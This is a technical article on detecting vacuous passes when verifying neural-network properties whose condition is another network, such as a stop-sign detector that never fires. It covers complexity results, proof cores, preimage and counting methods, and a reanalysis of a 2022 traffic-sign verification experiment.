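*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a complete verifier automates this check by splitting on whether a ReLU is active (passes its input through) or inactive (outputs 0). Before each split, the verifier runs a linear programming solver on the linear constraints, which may find a conflict or a solution that also satisfies every ReLU. The detector never fires if every branch ends in a conflict.

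Each conflict comes with a short certificate that anyone can check without trusting the solver that found it. By the Farkas lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some list of multipliers combines them into a plainly false statement. In the first case above, g = x₁ − x₂ − 1.2. Using x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0 once each gives g ≤ −0.2, and combining this with g > 0 gives 0 < −0.2.

However, a proof that a detector never fires can contain many sums to check, whereas a single input that makes it fire proves that it can. Isac and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, an aircraft benchmark whose networks have only 300 hidden units. Their proofs contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers on average, which they cut to about 53,000 by removing unnecessary steps.

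### Why the query is hard in the worst case

The networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark encode logical formulas. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives a construction of this kind that applies directly to detectors. It starts from a formula made of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, such as "a or not b or c", and the formula is true if every clause has at least one true alternative. The network works as follows:

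1. Each variable has an input x between 0 and 1.
2. Two hidden values represent the variable and its negation: clip(2x − 1) and clip(1 − 2x), where clip raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. A few ReLUs can compute it. At most one of the two values is above 0, depending on which side of 0.5 the input falls.
3. Each clause has a value, which is the clipped sum of its alternatives.
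4. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)).

If some assignment makes the formula true, setting the inputs to the matching 0s and 1s makes every clause value 1, and the output is 1. Now suppose no assignment makes the formula true. Rounding each coordinate of any input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment under which some clause has only false alternatives. The hidden values for those alternatives were already 0 before the rounding, so that clause contributes nothing. The other q − 1 clauses contribute at most 1 each, so the output is 0 for every input in the cube. The detector can therefore fire if and only if some assignment makes the formula true.

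The shortest contradictory formula is "a and not a". Its two clause values are clip(2a − 1) and clip(1 − 2a), which add up to |2a − 1|, so the output is ReLU(|2a − 1| − 1), which is always 0. This is almost the same as the detector from the beginning of the section. It has two hidden units that can't both be high, and their sum could pass the threshold only if both were. In a formula with hundreds of clauses, the contradiction can involve dozens of variables, and no known method always finds it quickly.

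Wurm's network has several hidden layers, but *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the question is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer. The proof starts from a problem about graphs whose edges carry positive and negative whole numbers. The problem is to decide whether one can divide the vertices into two groups so that the numbers on the edges between the groups add up to more than zero.

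Absolute differences, like the one in the small detector, are enough to encode this problem. Each vertex gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the score is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's number times |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs split the vertices into two groups, and the score is the total of the numbers on the edges between them. For any other input, the score is an average of such totals, one for each threshold that could divide the inputs into "high" and "low", so it is positive only if at least one of those totals is. A graph with two vertices and one edge, numbered 1, gives |x₁ − x₂|.

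The work the query takes depends on the number of inputs and layers. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each one, and a brute-force method can go through them all. The number of pieces is at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d), where d is the number of inputs, ℓ is the number of layers including the output layer, and n is the largest number of units in a hidden layer. For one hidden layer of 100 units, this bound is about 10,000 pieces with 2 inputs and 10^100 with 50.

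Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that brute force is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming a standard conjecture about how long satisfiability takes. They call the question "positivity" and ask it about all possible inputs, but their lower bounds also apply to verification over a limited region. They also prove that approximating the highest score to within any constant factor is NP-hard. If the network is deep enough, the verification problem is NP-hard even with one input. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) traces the difficulty to the number of ReLU units and shows that it arises even when all the weights and biases are limited to three different values.

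Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, also prove hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and inputs of zeros and ones, and then turn to an easier question. Their algorithm looks at a random sample of the network's weights, and the size of the sample doesn't depend on the size of the network. With probability at least two-thirds, it accepts a network that is constantly zero and rejects one that is far from it, meaning that more than a given fraction of the network would have to change to make it zero on nearly all inputs. But acceptance would not answer the antecedent query, because a detector that fires on a few rare inputs can be very close to one that never fires.

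All these hardness results concern the worst case. Stop-sign detectors aren't trained to encode logical formulas, and a particular detector may be easy to check, like the one with two hidden units. The results still explain why "unknown" and timeouts are normal outcomes for the antecedent query, and why better engineering is unlikely to eliminate them.

### Looking for vacuity in the proof

An engineer who has already proved the original property might hope to learn from the proof whether it is vacuous, without running a second query. In the small example, the verifier had to refute three groups of constraints:

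- region: x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1;
- detector: the equations for h₁, h₂ and g, and the condition g > 0;
- controller: the equation f = x₁ + 0.5, and the condition f > 0.

An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that has no solution on its own. The hand proof used only the region and the detector, so those constraints form a core. Because the core contains no controller constraint, the same proof would work with any controller, and the pass is vacuous. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* applies this reasoning to conditions in ordinary programs. If the core uses only the P of a condition "P implies Q", P can never be true.

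Even a core that contains controller constraints doesn't show that the detector can fire. Suppose the controller computes f = x₁ − 2, which is negative whenever x₁ ≤ 1, so that it never accelerates in the region. The query now has two cores. One consists of the region and the detector, as before. The other consists of x₁ ≤ 1, f = x₁ − 2 and f > 0, and doesn't involve the detector. If the solver returns the second one, the proof appears to be about the controller, even though the detector still never fires.

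In *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, Simmonds, Davies and colleagues give a similar example with two independent components, one of which keeps p true while the other keeps q true. The property "p is always true or q is always true" is then vacuous in both p and q, but a proof of it may use only p, which makes p look essential. They conclude that examining a single proof cannot rule out vacuity, whatever the method.

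Solvers also tend to return cores with constraints that the proof doesn't need, and a controller constraint can be one of them. *Static Coverage* reports no problems from this in Dafny code, but describes the evidence as anecdotal. Removing constraints one at a time and checking whether the rest still conflict produces a minimal core, but takes more solver runs. A minimal core doesn't help with the controller that never accelerates, because both of its cores can be minimal.

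In model checking, a part of the property can be irrelevant and still appear in every core. In one of Simmonds and colleagues' examples, p and q are true at the start, and q is true after any state where p is true. The property is "at the next step, p or q". It holds because q is true at the next step, so the p in the property has no effect. But the proof that q is true relies on p being true at the start, so p still appears in the core. An engineer can avoid this confusion in the stop-sign query by tracking constraints instead of variables. Setting the consequent to false has the same effect as deleting the condition f > 0, so the pass is vacuous in the consequent exactly when some core does not contain that condition.

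VaqTree, a tool by Simmonds and colleagues, first examines the proof from the original run, then launches extra runs only for the parts this doesn't settle. They tested it on 121 properties, 99 of them vacuous. The most thorough version of the analysis reduced the number of extra runs by 40% or more in 54 of the 99. The stop-sign property needs only one extra run, the antecedent query, so the reduction would matter mainly to someone who checks thousands of regions.

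Kedar Namjoshi had earlier defined vacuity in terms of proofs. In *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004), he argues that vacuity is a problem with a model checker's justification for its answer, and that the usual definitions are too broad. According to Simmonds and colleagues, he counts a subformula as vacuous only if no proof uses it, whereas they require only one proof that doesn't use it. The two definitions disagree about the controller that never accelerates. Some proof ignores the detector and some proof ignores the controller, so the pass is vacuous in both by the broader definition, but in neither by Namjoshi's. His definition suits someone who wants fewer warnings, but the broader one seems safer for neural detectors, because an engineer needs to know that the detector never fires even if the controller would have passed without it.

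Recent verifiers for neural networks already keep much of the record that a proof-based test would need, although not to detect vacuity. Isac and colleagues use it to make proofs smaller. Their method first works backward from each conflict and discards every intermediate result that the conflict doesn't depend on. On ACAS Xu, this step alone made proofs about 80% smaller, so a log of everything a verifier derived can include many steps the proof doesn't use. The same bookkeeping could detect some vacuous passes. If neither the controller's equations nor the condition f > 0 contributes to any remaining step, the proof doesn't depend on the controller.

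Li and Li use minimal cores for a different purpose, to save work after compressing a network by rounding its weights or removing units. They record which combinations of active and inactive units were impossible in the original network, reduce each to a minimal core, and check whether that core is still impossible in the compressed network.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse impossible combinations across related queries on the same network, and report speedups of up to 1.9 times. A combination that is impossible in one query stays impossible in any stricter query. The original stop-sign query is stricter than the antecedent query because it adds the condition f > 0 on the controller. If the engineer merges the detector and the controller into one network, the verifier could therefore run the antecedent query first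 and carry everything it learned over to the original query. If the antecedent query shows that the detector never fires, the original query is unnecessary. Reuse in the opposite order is not safe, because a combination may be impossible in the original query only because of the condition on the controller.

### Rounding errors near the threshold

The detector with the threshold of 1.2 misses firing by 0.2, far more than any rounding error in a network of this size. Rounding can matter when the highest score is close to 0. For example, the detector g = x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2, has a highest score of 0 in exact arithmetic, so it never fires. Double precision, with about 16 significant digits, can't represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly. The computed score at the corner (0.1, 0.2) is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the detector fires. In single precision, with about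 7 digits, the same sum comes to exactly 0 and the detector doesn't fire. A witness that a verifier finds in double precision may therefore not fire the detector when the deployed network runs in single precision.

The strict inequality in g > 0 also causes trouble. Linear programming solvers work with "at least" and "at most", so a verifier built on one has to replace g > 0 with g ≥ 0 or with g ≥ some small margin. With g ≥ 0, the corner (0.1, 0.2) counts as a solution even in exact arithmetic, although the detector doesn't fire there.

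A verifier's proof that a detector never fires could also be wrong because of rounding errors. Isac and colleagues note this risk for verifiers in general, which typically use floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be too slow. This is one reason to produce certificates that a separate program can check. One of their 180 ACAS Xu queries either failed that check or ran out of memory, and they suspect that the verifier was numerically unstable on it.

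An engineer can avoid most of these problems by requiring a margin, for instance by searching for an input with g(x) ≥ 0.01 and then running the detector on it in the deployed system's arithmetic. The right margin depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying g by 1,000 makes every margin 1,000 times larger without changing which inputs make the detector fire. The engineer can therefore also check whether the detector still fires when the witness is moved slightly. If changing the last stored digit of one input stops it from firing, the witness is probably a rounding artifact and too weak a basis for calling the pass non-vacuous.

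## A small detector that fires on one percent of the region

Two changes to the constructed example turn its vacuous pass into a genuine one. The region is still the unit square, and the hidden units h₁ and h₂ still add up to |x₁ − x₂|. The detector's threshold drops from 1.2 to 0.9, and the controller gets a new formula:

- g = h₁ + h₂ − 0.9
- f = 0.8 − h₁ − h₂

The detector now fires when the two inputs differ by more than 0.9, and the controller accelerates when they differ by less than 0.8. g + f is −0.1 for every input, so g and f are never both positive, and the property "if the detector fires, the controller does not accelerate" holds. The property also passes the replacement test. The consequent matters because the detector fires at (1, 0), where g is 0.1, and the antecedent matters because the controller accelerates at (0.5, 0.5), where f is 0.8.

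But the firing set is only two triangles in the corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with two sides of length 0.1, and their total area is 0.01. The proof rules out acceleration on 1% of the square and doesn't constrain the controller on the rest. That is what the engineer wanted if the corners contain every stop sign the car will meet, but if they contain only inputs that never occur, the proof is useless to her even though it isn't vacuous.

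### Cells where the detector is silent

Splitting the region into 100 equal cells with sides of 0.1 gives more detail than a single verdict. In the cell where x₁ runs from 0.5 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.3, the difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.4, so interval bounds show that g is at most −0.5. The verifier can therefore prove the property on this cell without analyzing the controller.

The same is true of 98 of the 100 cells. The upper bound on g is exactly 0 in four of these, so a tool that rounds its bounds outward might leave those four undecided. The other two cells are in the corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where g can reach 0.1. The bounds on f in these two cells are −0.2 and 0, so the controller never accelerates there, which completes the proof.

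Each of these 100 smaller proofs is vacuous, because 98 don't depend on the controller and the other two don't depend on the detector. This is bound to happen when the cells are small enough, since at any single input the property holds for at least one of these two reasons. The same applies to small regions around individual photographs, so a vacuous pass in one of them is unremarkable. The engineer learns more from how many regions pass because the detector is silent, and which ones.

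The share of cells that a verifier closes by silence, meaning it proves that the detector never fires there, could measure how little a proof depends on the controller. If the cells are equal in size and the detector is silent in 98 of 100, it fires on at most 2% of the region. But the share also depends on the grid and on the method used to compute bounds. With four cells, interval bounds close none by silence, while linear relaxation closes two. With 10,000 cells, interval bounds close 9,890, or 98.9%, and finer grids approach 99%.

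A real verifier splits the region into cells of unequal size, so it would have to weight each cell by its volume. It would also have to check the detector first, or it would count cells where the detector does not fire as successes for the controller. The tools described below instead report related figures, such as the number of pieces in an approximation of the firing set and the share of the set that those pieces cover.

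### What random samples can establish

If an engineer draws 100 independent points uniformly from the region, each misses the firing set with probability 0.99, so all of them miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In that case, she sees no sign that the detector can fire. She needs 459 samples for a 99% chance of at least one hit, since 459 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.01.

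Even if the detector fires on none of the samples, they still give an upper bound on how often it fires. If it fires with probability p, then n samples all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n misses give 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 samples and 0.1% for 3,000. More samples lower the bound, but it never reaches zero.

Raising the threshold to 0.999 shrinks the triangles' sides to 0.001 and the firing set to one millionth of the square. Random sampling now needs about 4.6 million samples for a 99% chance of a hit. The change barely affects gradient search, because the threshold has no effect on the slope of the score. The earlier search from (0.6, 0.3) still ends at (1, 0), where the score is now 0.001.

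Gradient search can also fail where sampling succeeds. The detector ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.9) − 0.01 fires on 0.81% of the square, but its score is flat everywhere outside the two original triangles. A search that starts outside them has zero gradient and can't move, so about 99 in 100 random starts fail, while 1,000 random samples would almost certainly include a hit. It therefore makes sense to run both gradient search and sampling.

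### Enclosing the firing set

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that a network maps into that set. A firing set is the preimage of the outputs where g is greater than 0, restricted to the region. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) notes that computing a preimage exactly takes time exponential in the number of neurons. Researchers therefore approximate it with a larger set that contains it or a smaller set that it contains.

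An over-approximation contains every input that makes the detector fire, and possibly others. If it is empty, the detector never fires. Otherwise its volume is an upper limit on the volume of the firing set, but the detector may still never fire. An under-approximation contains only inputs that make the detector fire, so any point in it is a witness, and its volume is a lower limit on the volume of the firing set.

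*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that computes over-approximations of the firing set. Ordinary bounds are computed from the inputs to the output and can't use the condition that the detector fires, but INVPROP uses it to tighten the bounds on earlier layers. For example, h₂ is 0 in the quarter of the square where x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.5. If g is positive there, h₁ must exceed 0.9, so x₁ is above 0.9 and x₂ is below 0.1. The algorithm computes such limits in several directions, and together these limits enclose the firing set.

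A single enclosure of this kind is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The smallest convex shape around both triangles is a diagonal band across the square with an area of 0.19, nineteen times that of the firing set. Cutting the square into quarters first removes the problem because each triangle then gets its own enclosure.

Kotha and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small classifier with an extra output for inputs unlike its training data. They enclosed the set of inputs that it classifies as similar to that data. One convex enclosure had 4.39 times the volume of the true set and took about 4 seconds. Four enclosures, one per quadrant, reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. They warn that splitting the input space this way might not scale to higher dimensions, and that the computation needed to refine every layer's bounds grows with the square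 of the network's depth. They also used INVPROP for a different task, helping to verify the robustness of a network with 167,000 neurons. Their largest example of enclosing a preimage has six inputs.

PREMAP (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates preimages from inside and outside. On each piece of the region, it computes one linear function that is never above g and another that is never below it. The detector must fire where the lower function is positive and cannot fire where the upper one is negative. PREMAP then splits the piece with the largest estimated gap and repeats. In the quarter just described, g is the linear function x₁ − x₂ − 0.9, so both functions equal g and give the exact triangle.

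On a parking task with two inputs, an exact method took about 53 minutes on average, while PREMAP took about one second to find pieces that covered 94.5% of the preimage. The largest network in the experiments classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has six layers of 100 neurons. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP covered about 75% of the correctly classified images in six minutes, using 563 pieces. When a corner patch of 56 pixels could take any values, it covered only 21% before reaching its step limit.

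These results may not carry over to a detector that rarely fires. In some of the digit experiments, the preimage fills at least 80% of the region. PREMAP uses random samples to estimate the preimage's volume and set a target. If no sample makes the detector fire, the estimate and the target are both zero, and the search for an under-approximation stops before any splitting. Any piece PREMAP returns is guaranteed to lie inside the firing set regardless of the samples, but whether it finds one depends on them.

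Full coverage also doesn't prove that a detector never fires in a region if the coverage was estimated from samples. Zhang and colleagues report covering 100% of the inputs, "up to sampling error", on one digit region where a leading verifier returned "unknown". An engineer who covered the inputs where a detector doesn't fire could get the same figure and still miss a small part of the region where it does.

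### Counting the inputs that make it fire

Another approach is to count the points on a grid where the detector fires. With a spacing of 0.01, the square has 10,201 grid points, and the detector fires on 110 of them, or 1.08%. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents methods for counting violations of a safety property, which work equally well for counting inputs that make a detector fire.

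The exact method uses a verifier to check whether the detector fires anywhere in a box of inputs and whether it is silent anywhere in that box. If both are true, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. It ends with boxes that are entirely firing or entirely silent, and adds up the firing ones. This counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact method took more than three hours with two inputs and reached the 24-hour time limit with five.

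The approximate method, CountingProVe, cuts the box in two, keeps one half at random, and repeats until the box is small enough to count its firing points exactly. Suppose the original box contains 1,000 firing points. Each has a 1/2 chance of being in the half that is kept, so doubling the number in that half gives 1,000 on average, wherever the cut falls. After s cuts, the method multiplies the exact count by 2ˢ to estimate the total in the original box.

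A single estimate can be far too high, so the method divides it by a safety factor of 2^β. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, and it implies that the reduced estimate is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The method makes t independent runs and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if every run's result is. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the probability of this is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Applying the same method to the points where the detector does not fire gives an upper limit on the share where it does.

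On the ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe took about four hours per network and returned intervals 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide, including one from 0.45% to 5.01%. The advantage over plain sampling is hard to see here. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 uniform samples give an interval 3 percentage points wide with 99% confidence, and networks this small can process them in seconds.

Counting would be more useful for a detector that fires very rarely, but CountingProVe would probably do poorly there too. It uses sampled points where the detector fires to choose balanced cuts, and it cuts at random when it finds none. Most runs would then end in a box where the detector never fires, and because the method keeps the lowest result, its lower bound would be zero.

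Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, offer a guarantee that covers rare firing. Their estimate lies within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count, with a confidence that the user chooses. An estimate that close is zero exactly when the detector never fires, so it would answer the antecedent query with the chosen confidence. Baluta and colleagues show that no method, including Monte Carlo sampling, can always deliver this guarantee quickly unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

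The tool NPAQ translates the network and the property into a logical formula, divides the formula's solutions at random into small buckets, uses a solver to count the solutions in one bucket, and multiplies by the number of buckets to estimate the total. It handles only binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. The largest network tested had 51,410 parameters, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within a limit of 24 hours each. An engineer can't binarize an ordinary detector and use the copy's count for the original, because the conversion generally changes which inputs make the detector fire.

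More recent work scales better but gives weaker guarantees. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which uses randomized decision trees to propose parts of the region where a network's output has the desired property, then refines them with further samples. It gives statistical guarantees on how pure the proposed parts are and how much of the preimage they cover. For the antecedent query, impurity matters little because the engineer can check any proposed witness by running it through the detector.

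### Ranking vacuous passes by how surprising they are

A related problem arose in model checking, where users found some vacuity reports alarming and others pointless. *A framework for ranking vacuity results* (Ben-David and Kupferman, 2013) proposes ranking the reports by the probability that the mutated property, in which part of the original is replaced, holds on a random run of a system. The lower this probability, the more seriously the user should take the report.

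The example is the request property, with "ready" in place of the acknowledgement, so the two mutations are "no request ever occurs" and "ready keeps occurring forever". If a coin toss decides at each step whether there is a request, the chance of seeing none in n steps is 1 in 2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. If coin tosses also decide when the system is ready, "ready" will keep occurring forever with probability 1. A system without requests is therefore the more alarming finding, which matches what users say.

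The ranking's usefulness depends on how it defines a random run. If the "request" is an emergency signal that a healthy system never sends, its absence still has probability 0 under coin tosses and gets the highest rank, even though nothing is wrong. The coin-toss probabilities also don't depend on a particular detector's weights.

The underlying idea suits neural detectors if the engineer asks how likely it is that a working detector would not fire. A vacuous pass around an image of a clearly visible stop sign then belongs at the top of her list, and one around an image of an empty motorway belongs at the bottom.

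### Why volume misleads for images

Treating every point as equally important seems natural in the unit square but not for images, because almost every possible image is colored noise. A detector that fires on every realistic stop sign could cover practically none of the volume, and one that never fires on a stop sign could cover half of it by firing on half of all noise images.

Volume is misleading even close to a single image. For the 784-pixel digit images, letting each pixel change by up to 0.07 instead of 0.06 multiplies the volume of the region by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵². Suppose a detector fires on every image in the smaller region and nowhere else in the larger one. It recognizes the digit under every change of up to 0.06 per pixel, yet it fires on only about one part in 10⁵² of the larger region. No feasible number of uniform samples from that region could be expected to find a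 hit.

A better measure is the probability that the detector fires on an input the system receives in operation. This probability can be higher or lower than the firing set's volume, which is 1% of the square. Suppose half of the inputs are spread evenly over the corner cell at (1, 0), where the small detector fires on half of the area, and the rest are spread evenly over the whole square. The firing probability is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 25.5%. If the two coordinates of each input instead come from sensors whose readings always agree to within 0.1, the probability is zero.

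Measuring this probability requires a model of the inputs. Baluta and colleagues weight all inputs equally and leave other weightings to future work. The simplest model is a collection of recordings from the road. If the frames are independent and representative, the 3/n rule applies directly, and 3,000 frames without a firing put the probability below about 0.1%. But 3,000 consecutive frames at 30 per second cover only 100 seconds of one drive, perhaps on a single stretch of motorway. Frames from many separate drives are better evidence, though they still represent only the places and weather in which they were recorded. A learned model of realistic inputs can generate scenes beyond the recordings, but then the estimate also depends on how well that model matches the road.

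## The stop-sign property and the traffic-sign experiment of 2022

Xie and colleagues built a verifier for properties with neural conditions and tried it on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The verifier found counterexamples in nearly every task. The exception was one traffic-sign property, which it proved for every pair of networks, probably because the detectors never fired. The researchers suspected this, but neither version of their paper reports a query to check whether the antecedent could be satisfied.

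### Specification networks and NeSAL

Xie and colleagues use the name "specification network" for a network that represents a concept in a property, as the stop-sign detector does. They suggest that engineers could train one or download one from a public repository, and that regulators or certification bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks. If an official stop-sign detector never fired in the region that manufacturers had to check, every manufacturer's controller would pass, regardless of its behavior.

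The authors write their properties in NeSAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. A NeSAL property has a precondition on the inputs, a list of assignments that run each network and store its output, and a postcondition. The stop-sign property looks like this:

{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

This is slightly stricter than "the controller does not accelerate" because the controller can also output "left" or "right". A controller that steers left at a stop sign violates the NeSAL property but satisfies the weaker one.

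### One query for both networks

To check a property, the verifier translates both networks into logic. Every neuron gets a variable X for its output, and a ReLU neuron also gets a variable Y for the weighted sum it receives. If Y ≤ 0 then X = 0, and if Y > 0 then X = Y. In the small detector from the worked examples, the unit h₁ would have Y = x₁ − x₂ and X = h₁. Joining the rules for all the neurons of f gives a formula φ_f that is true exactly when the variables have the values f computes. The formula φ_g is built the same way for the detector.

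The property holds if the following formula, ψ, is true for all values of the variables:

(precondition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g) → postcondition.

The solver looks for an exception, so it receives the negation:

precondition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ not postcondition.

Xie and colleagues point out that, at this level, it makes no difference how many networks a formula contains or which of them are specification networks, so they could reuse Marabou, an existing complete verifier. They extended its input language to accept several networks, made it track which variables belong to which network, and changed its reports so that a counterexample can include inputs to more than one network. But because the solver treats the detector's neurons like any others, nothing triggers a warning if the detector's condition can't be met.

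Theorem 1 in the extended version of the paper mistakenly states that f satisfies the property if and only if the negation of ψ is "satisfiable", when it should be "unsatisfiable". The theorem's next sentence explains that a solution to the negation gives inputs that violate the property, and Xie and colleagues state the rule correctly elsewhere in the paper. Isac (2026) teaches the same convention in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. Read literally, the theorem would swap the experiment's proofs and violations.

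### Property P1 on digits and traffic signs

For their experiments, the authors simplified the stop-sign property to one they call P1: if the detector for class c fires, the classifier outputs c. The classifier f takes the controller's place and sorts images into ten digits or 43 kinds of traffic sign. The detector g decides only whether an image belongs to class c. In NeSAL:

{true}
y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x)
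{y₂ = 1 → argmax(y₁) = c}

Here argmax(y₁) is the class with the highest score. Both networks read the same x, so the precondition doesn't need to link their inputs, and "true" allows any input. Taken literally, the region R for the traffic signs is every list of 256 real numbers, including values that no pixel can have. Neither version of the paper gives narrower bounds, but readers can check the published code to see whether the actual runs used any.

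The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The traffic signs came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 39,209 training and 12,630 test images. The experiment used only the first ten GTSRB classes, with images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels to keep verification tractable. The networks had 256 inputs, one per pixel, so their input contained no color information.

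| Dataset | Inputs | Classifier's hidden layers | Detector's hidden layers | Result for P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 3 layers of 10 | 3 layers of 10 | counterexample in every finished task, one timeout |
| GTSRB | 256 | 3 layers of 12 | 3 layers of 5 | proved in every task |

For each class, Xie and colleagues trained one classifier and one detector. They repeated this five times with different networks, giving 50 pairs per dataset. Each task had a 30-minute limit.

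The evaluation also covered two other properties, one with an autoencoder as its condition and one that compares the outputs of two networks, which brought the total to 2,200 tasks. The verifier found a counterexample in every task for these two properties, so the 50 traffic-sign proofs of P1 are the only proofs in the evaluation.

This matters less than it might seem for the paper's aims, which were to show that a verifier for such properties can run on existing tools and can return more informative counterexamples. The work did not involve training any network to satisfy the properties. But the paper also concludes that the verifier is effective on a diverse set of properties, and its evidence for proofs, as opposed to counterexamples, is 50 results that may all be vacuous.

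### What could explain fifty proofs

Every MNIST counterexample is also a witness, so every MNIST detector in a finished task can fire. The counterexamples don't prove that the classifiers misread digits, because the precondition allows any input and the counterexamples may look like noise.

The traffic-sign proofs have at least three possible explanations:

- The networks agree: wherever the detector for class c fires, the classifier really does output c.
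- The classifier outputs c on every input, so the detector makes no difference.
- The detector never fires.

It is hard to believe that the two networks agree in all 50 pairs. They would have to agree on noise as well as on traffic signs, since P1 covers both, and their training did not require that. On MNIST, the networks did not agree in any pair from a finished task. A particular pair could still agree, especially if the detector fires on only a tiny set of inputs.

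A constant classifier can't account for most of the proofs either. A network that learns nothing useful from its images tends to predict the most common class in its training data, regardless of the c in the property. If every classifier had collapsed in this way, P1 would hold for that one class whatever the detector did, but it would hold for the other nine only if the detector never fired.

That leaves silent detectors as the best explanation for most of the 50 proofs. Xie and colleagues came to think so too. In the extended version of their paper, they write only that they believe the low resolution of the images causes the classifiers to satisfy P1. In the version published at the IJCAI conference, they write that they believe the low resolution "caused property P1 to be vacuously true", because the detector did not detect the correct class.

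Both statements are beliefs about the cause, and the second doesn't establish that the proof is vacuous. A detector can miss the sign in every photograph and still fire on noise. If it does, the classifier has to output c on that noise, so the proof isn't vacuous.

The two datasets differed in resolution, but the traffic-sign detectors also had five units per layer instead of ten, and their classifiers chose among 43 classes instead of ten. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

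### The query that would decide it

For each traffic-sign pair, the antecedent query asks whether any input x, within the same bounds as the original run, makes the detector output 1. NeSAL can already express this, with the detector in the role of the network under verification:

{true} y ← g(x) {y ≠ 1}

A counterexample to this property is a witness. A proof of it would show that P1 passed vacuously for that pair.

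The query would take little computation. A traffic-sign detector has 15 hidden ReLUs, so an exact case split needs at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 linear programs. The original queries were larger because they also included the classifier's 36 ReLUs, and the verifier finished all of them within the time limit.

Running the detectors on the test images first would take even less computation. Running all 50 detectors on all 12,630 images takes about 630,000 runs of about 1,340 multiplications each, which a laptop could finish in seconds. Only the detectors that do not fire on any image within the bounds would then need the verifier.

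The same images can test whether a classifier is constant, because a single output other than c rules that out. If the detector can fire, the classifier isn't constant, and the original query is still unsatisfiable, then the proof depends on both networks, which would be a surprising result worth publishing.

Anyone who repeats the experiment should use the original version of Marabou or record the change. The tool has developed a lot since, and Wu et al. (2024), describing version 2.0, warn that the original system description no longer accurately describes what it can do. A newer version should give the same verdicts on the same networks, and if it doesn't, one of the runs contains an error.

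### Why a detector might never fire

If the antecedent query finds no witness, the engineer still has to find out why. The cause may be a mistake in the setup or a fault in the detector, or nothing may be wrong.

Mismatched input scaling is a common mistake in machine learning. Suppose an engineer trains a detector on pixel values from 0 to 255, and it fires when the average brightness of a patch exceeds 150. If the region R limits each pixel to values from 0 to 1, the detector's score, which is the average brightness minus 150, cannot exceed 1 − 150 = −149. Every image in R is almost black compared with the training data. To catch this, the engineer can take a few training images on which the detector fires, convert them exactly as the verification script does, and check that they lie inside R and get the same scores as before.

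A threshold can also be too high. Computing the highest score in the region, rather than only whether the detector fires, shows how far the threshold would have to drop. The first constructed detector had a highest score of −0.2, so lowering its threshold by slightly more than 0.2 would make it fire. The engineer should then check which inputs it fires on, because lowering the threshold doesn't help if the first inputs to cross it are noise. The translation into logic can also raise a threshold by accident. The traffic-sign detectors have two outputs, presumably one for "yes" and one for "no", and fire when "yes" is higher. A script that instead required the "yes" output to exceed a fixed value would be checking a different detector.

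Unbalanced training data can have the same effect as a high threshold, and this may be how low resolution keeps a detector from firing. Suppose one training image in 43 shows class c. A detector that fires only when class c is more likely than not then needs an image that is more than 42 times as typical of class c as of the other classes. If a blurred sign is only ten times as typical, the probability that it belongs to class c is 10/52, or about 19%, so the detector should not fire. If all the images are that blurred, the best detector is one that never fires, and its accuracy is 97.7% because 42 of every 43 images don't show class c.

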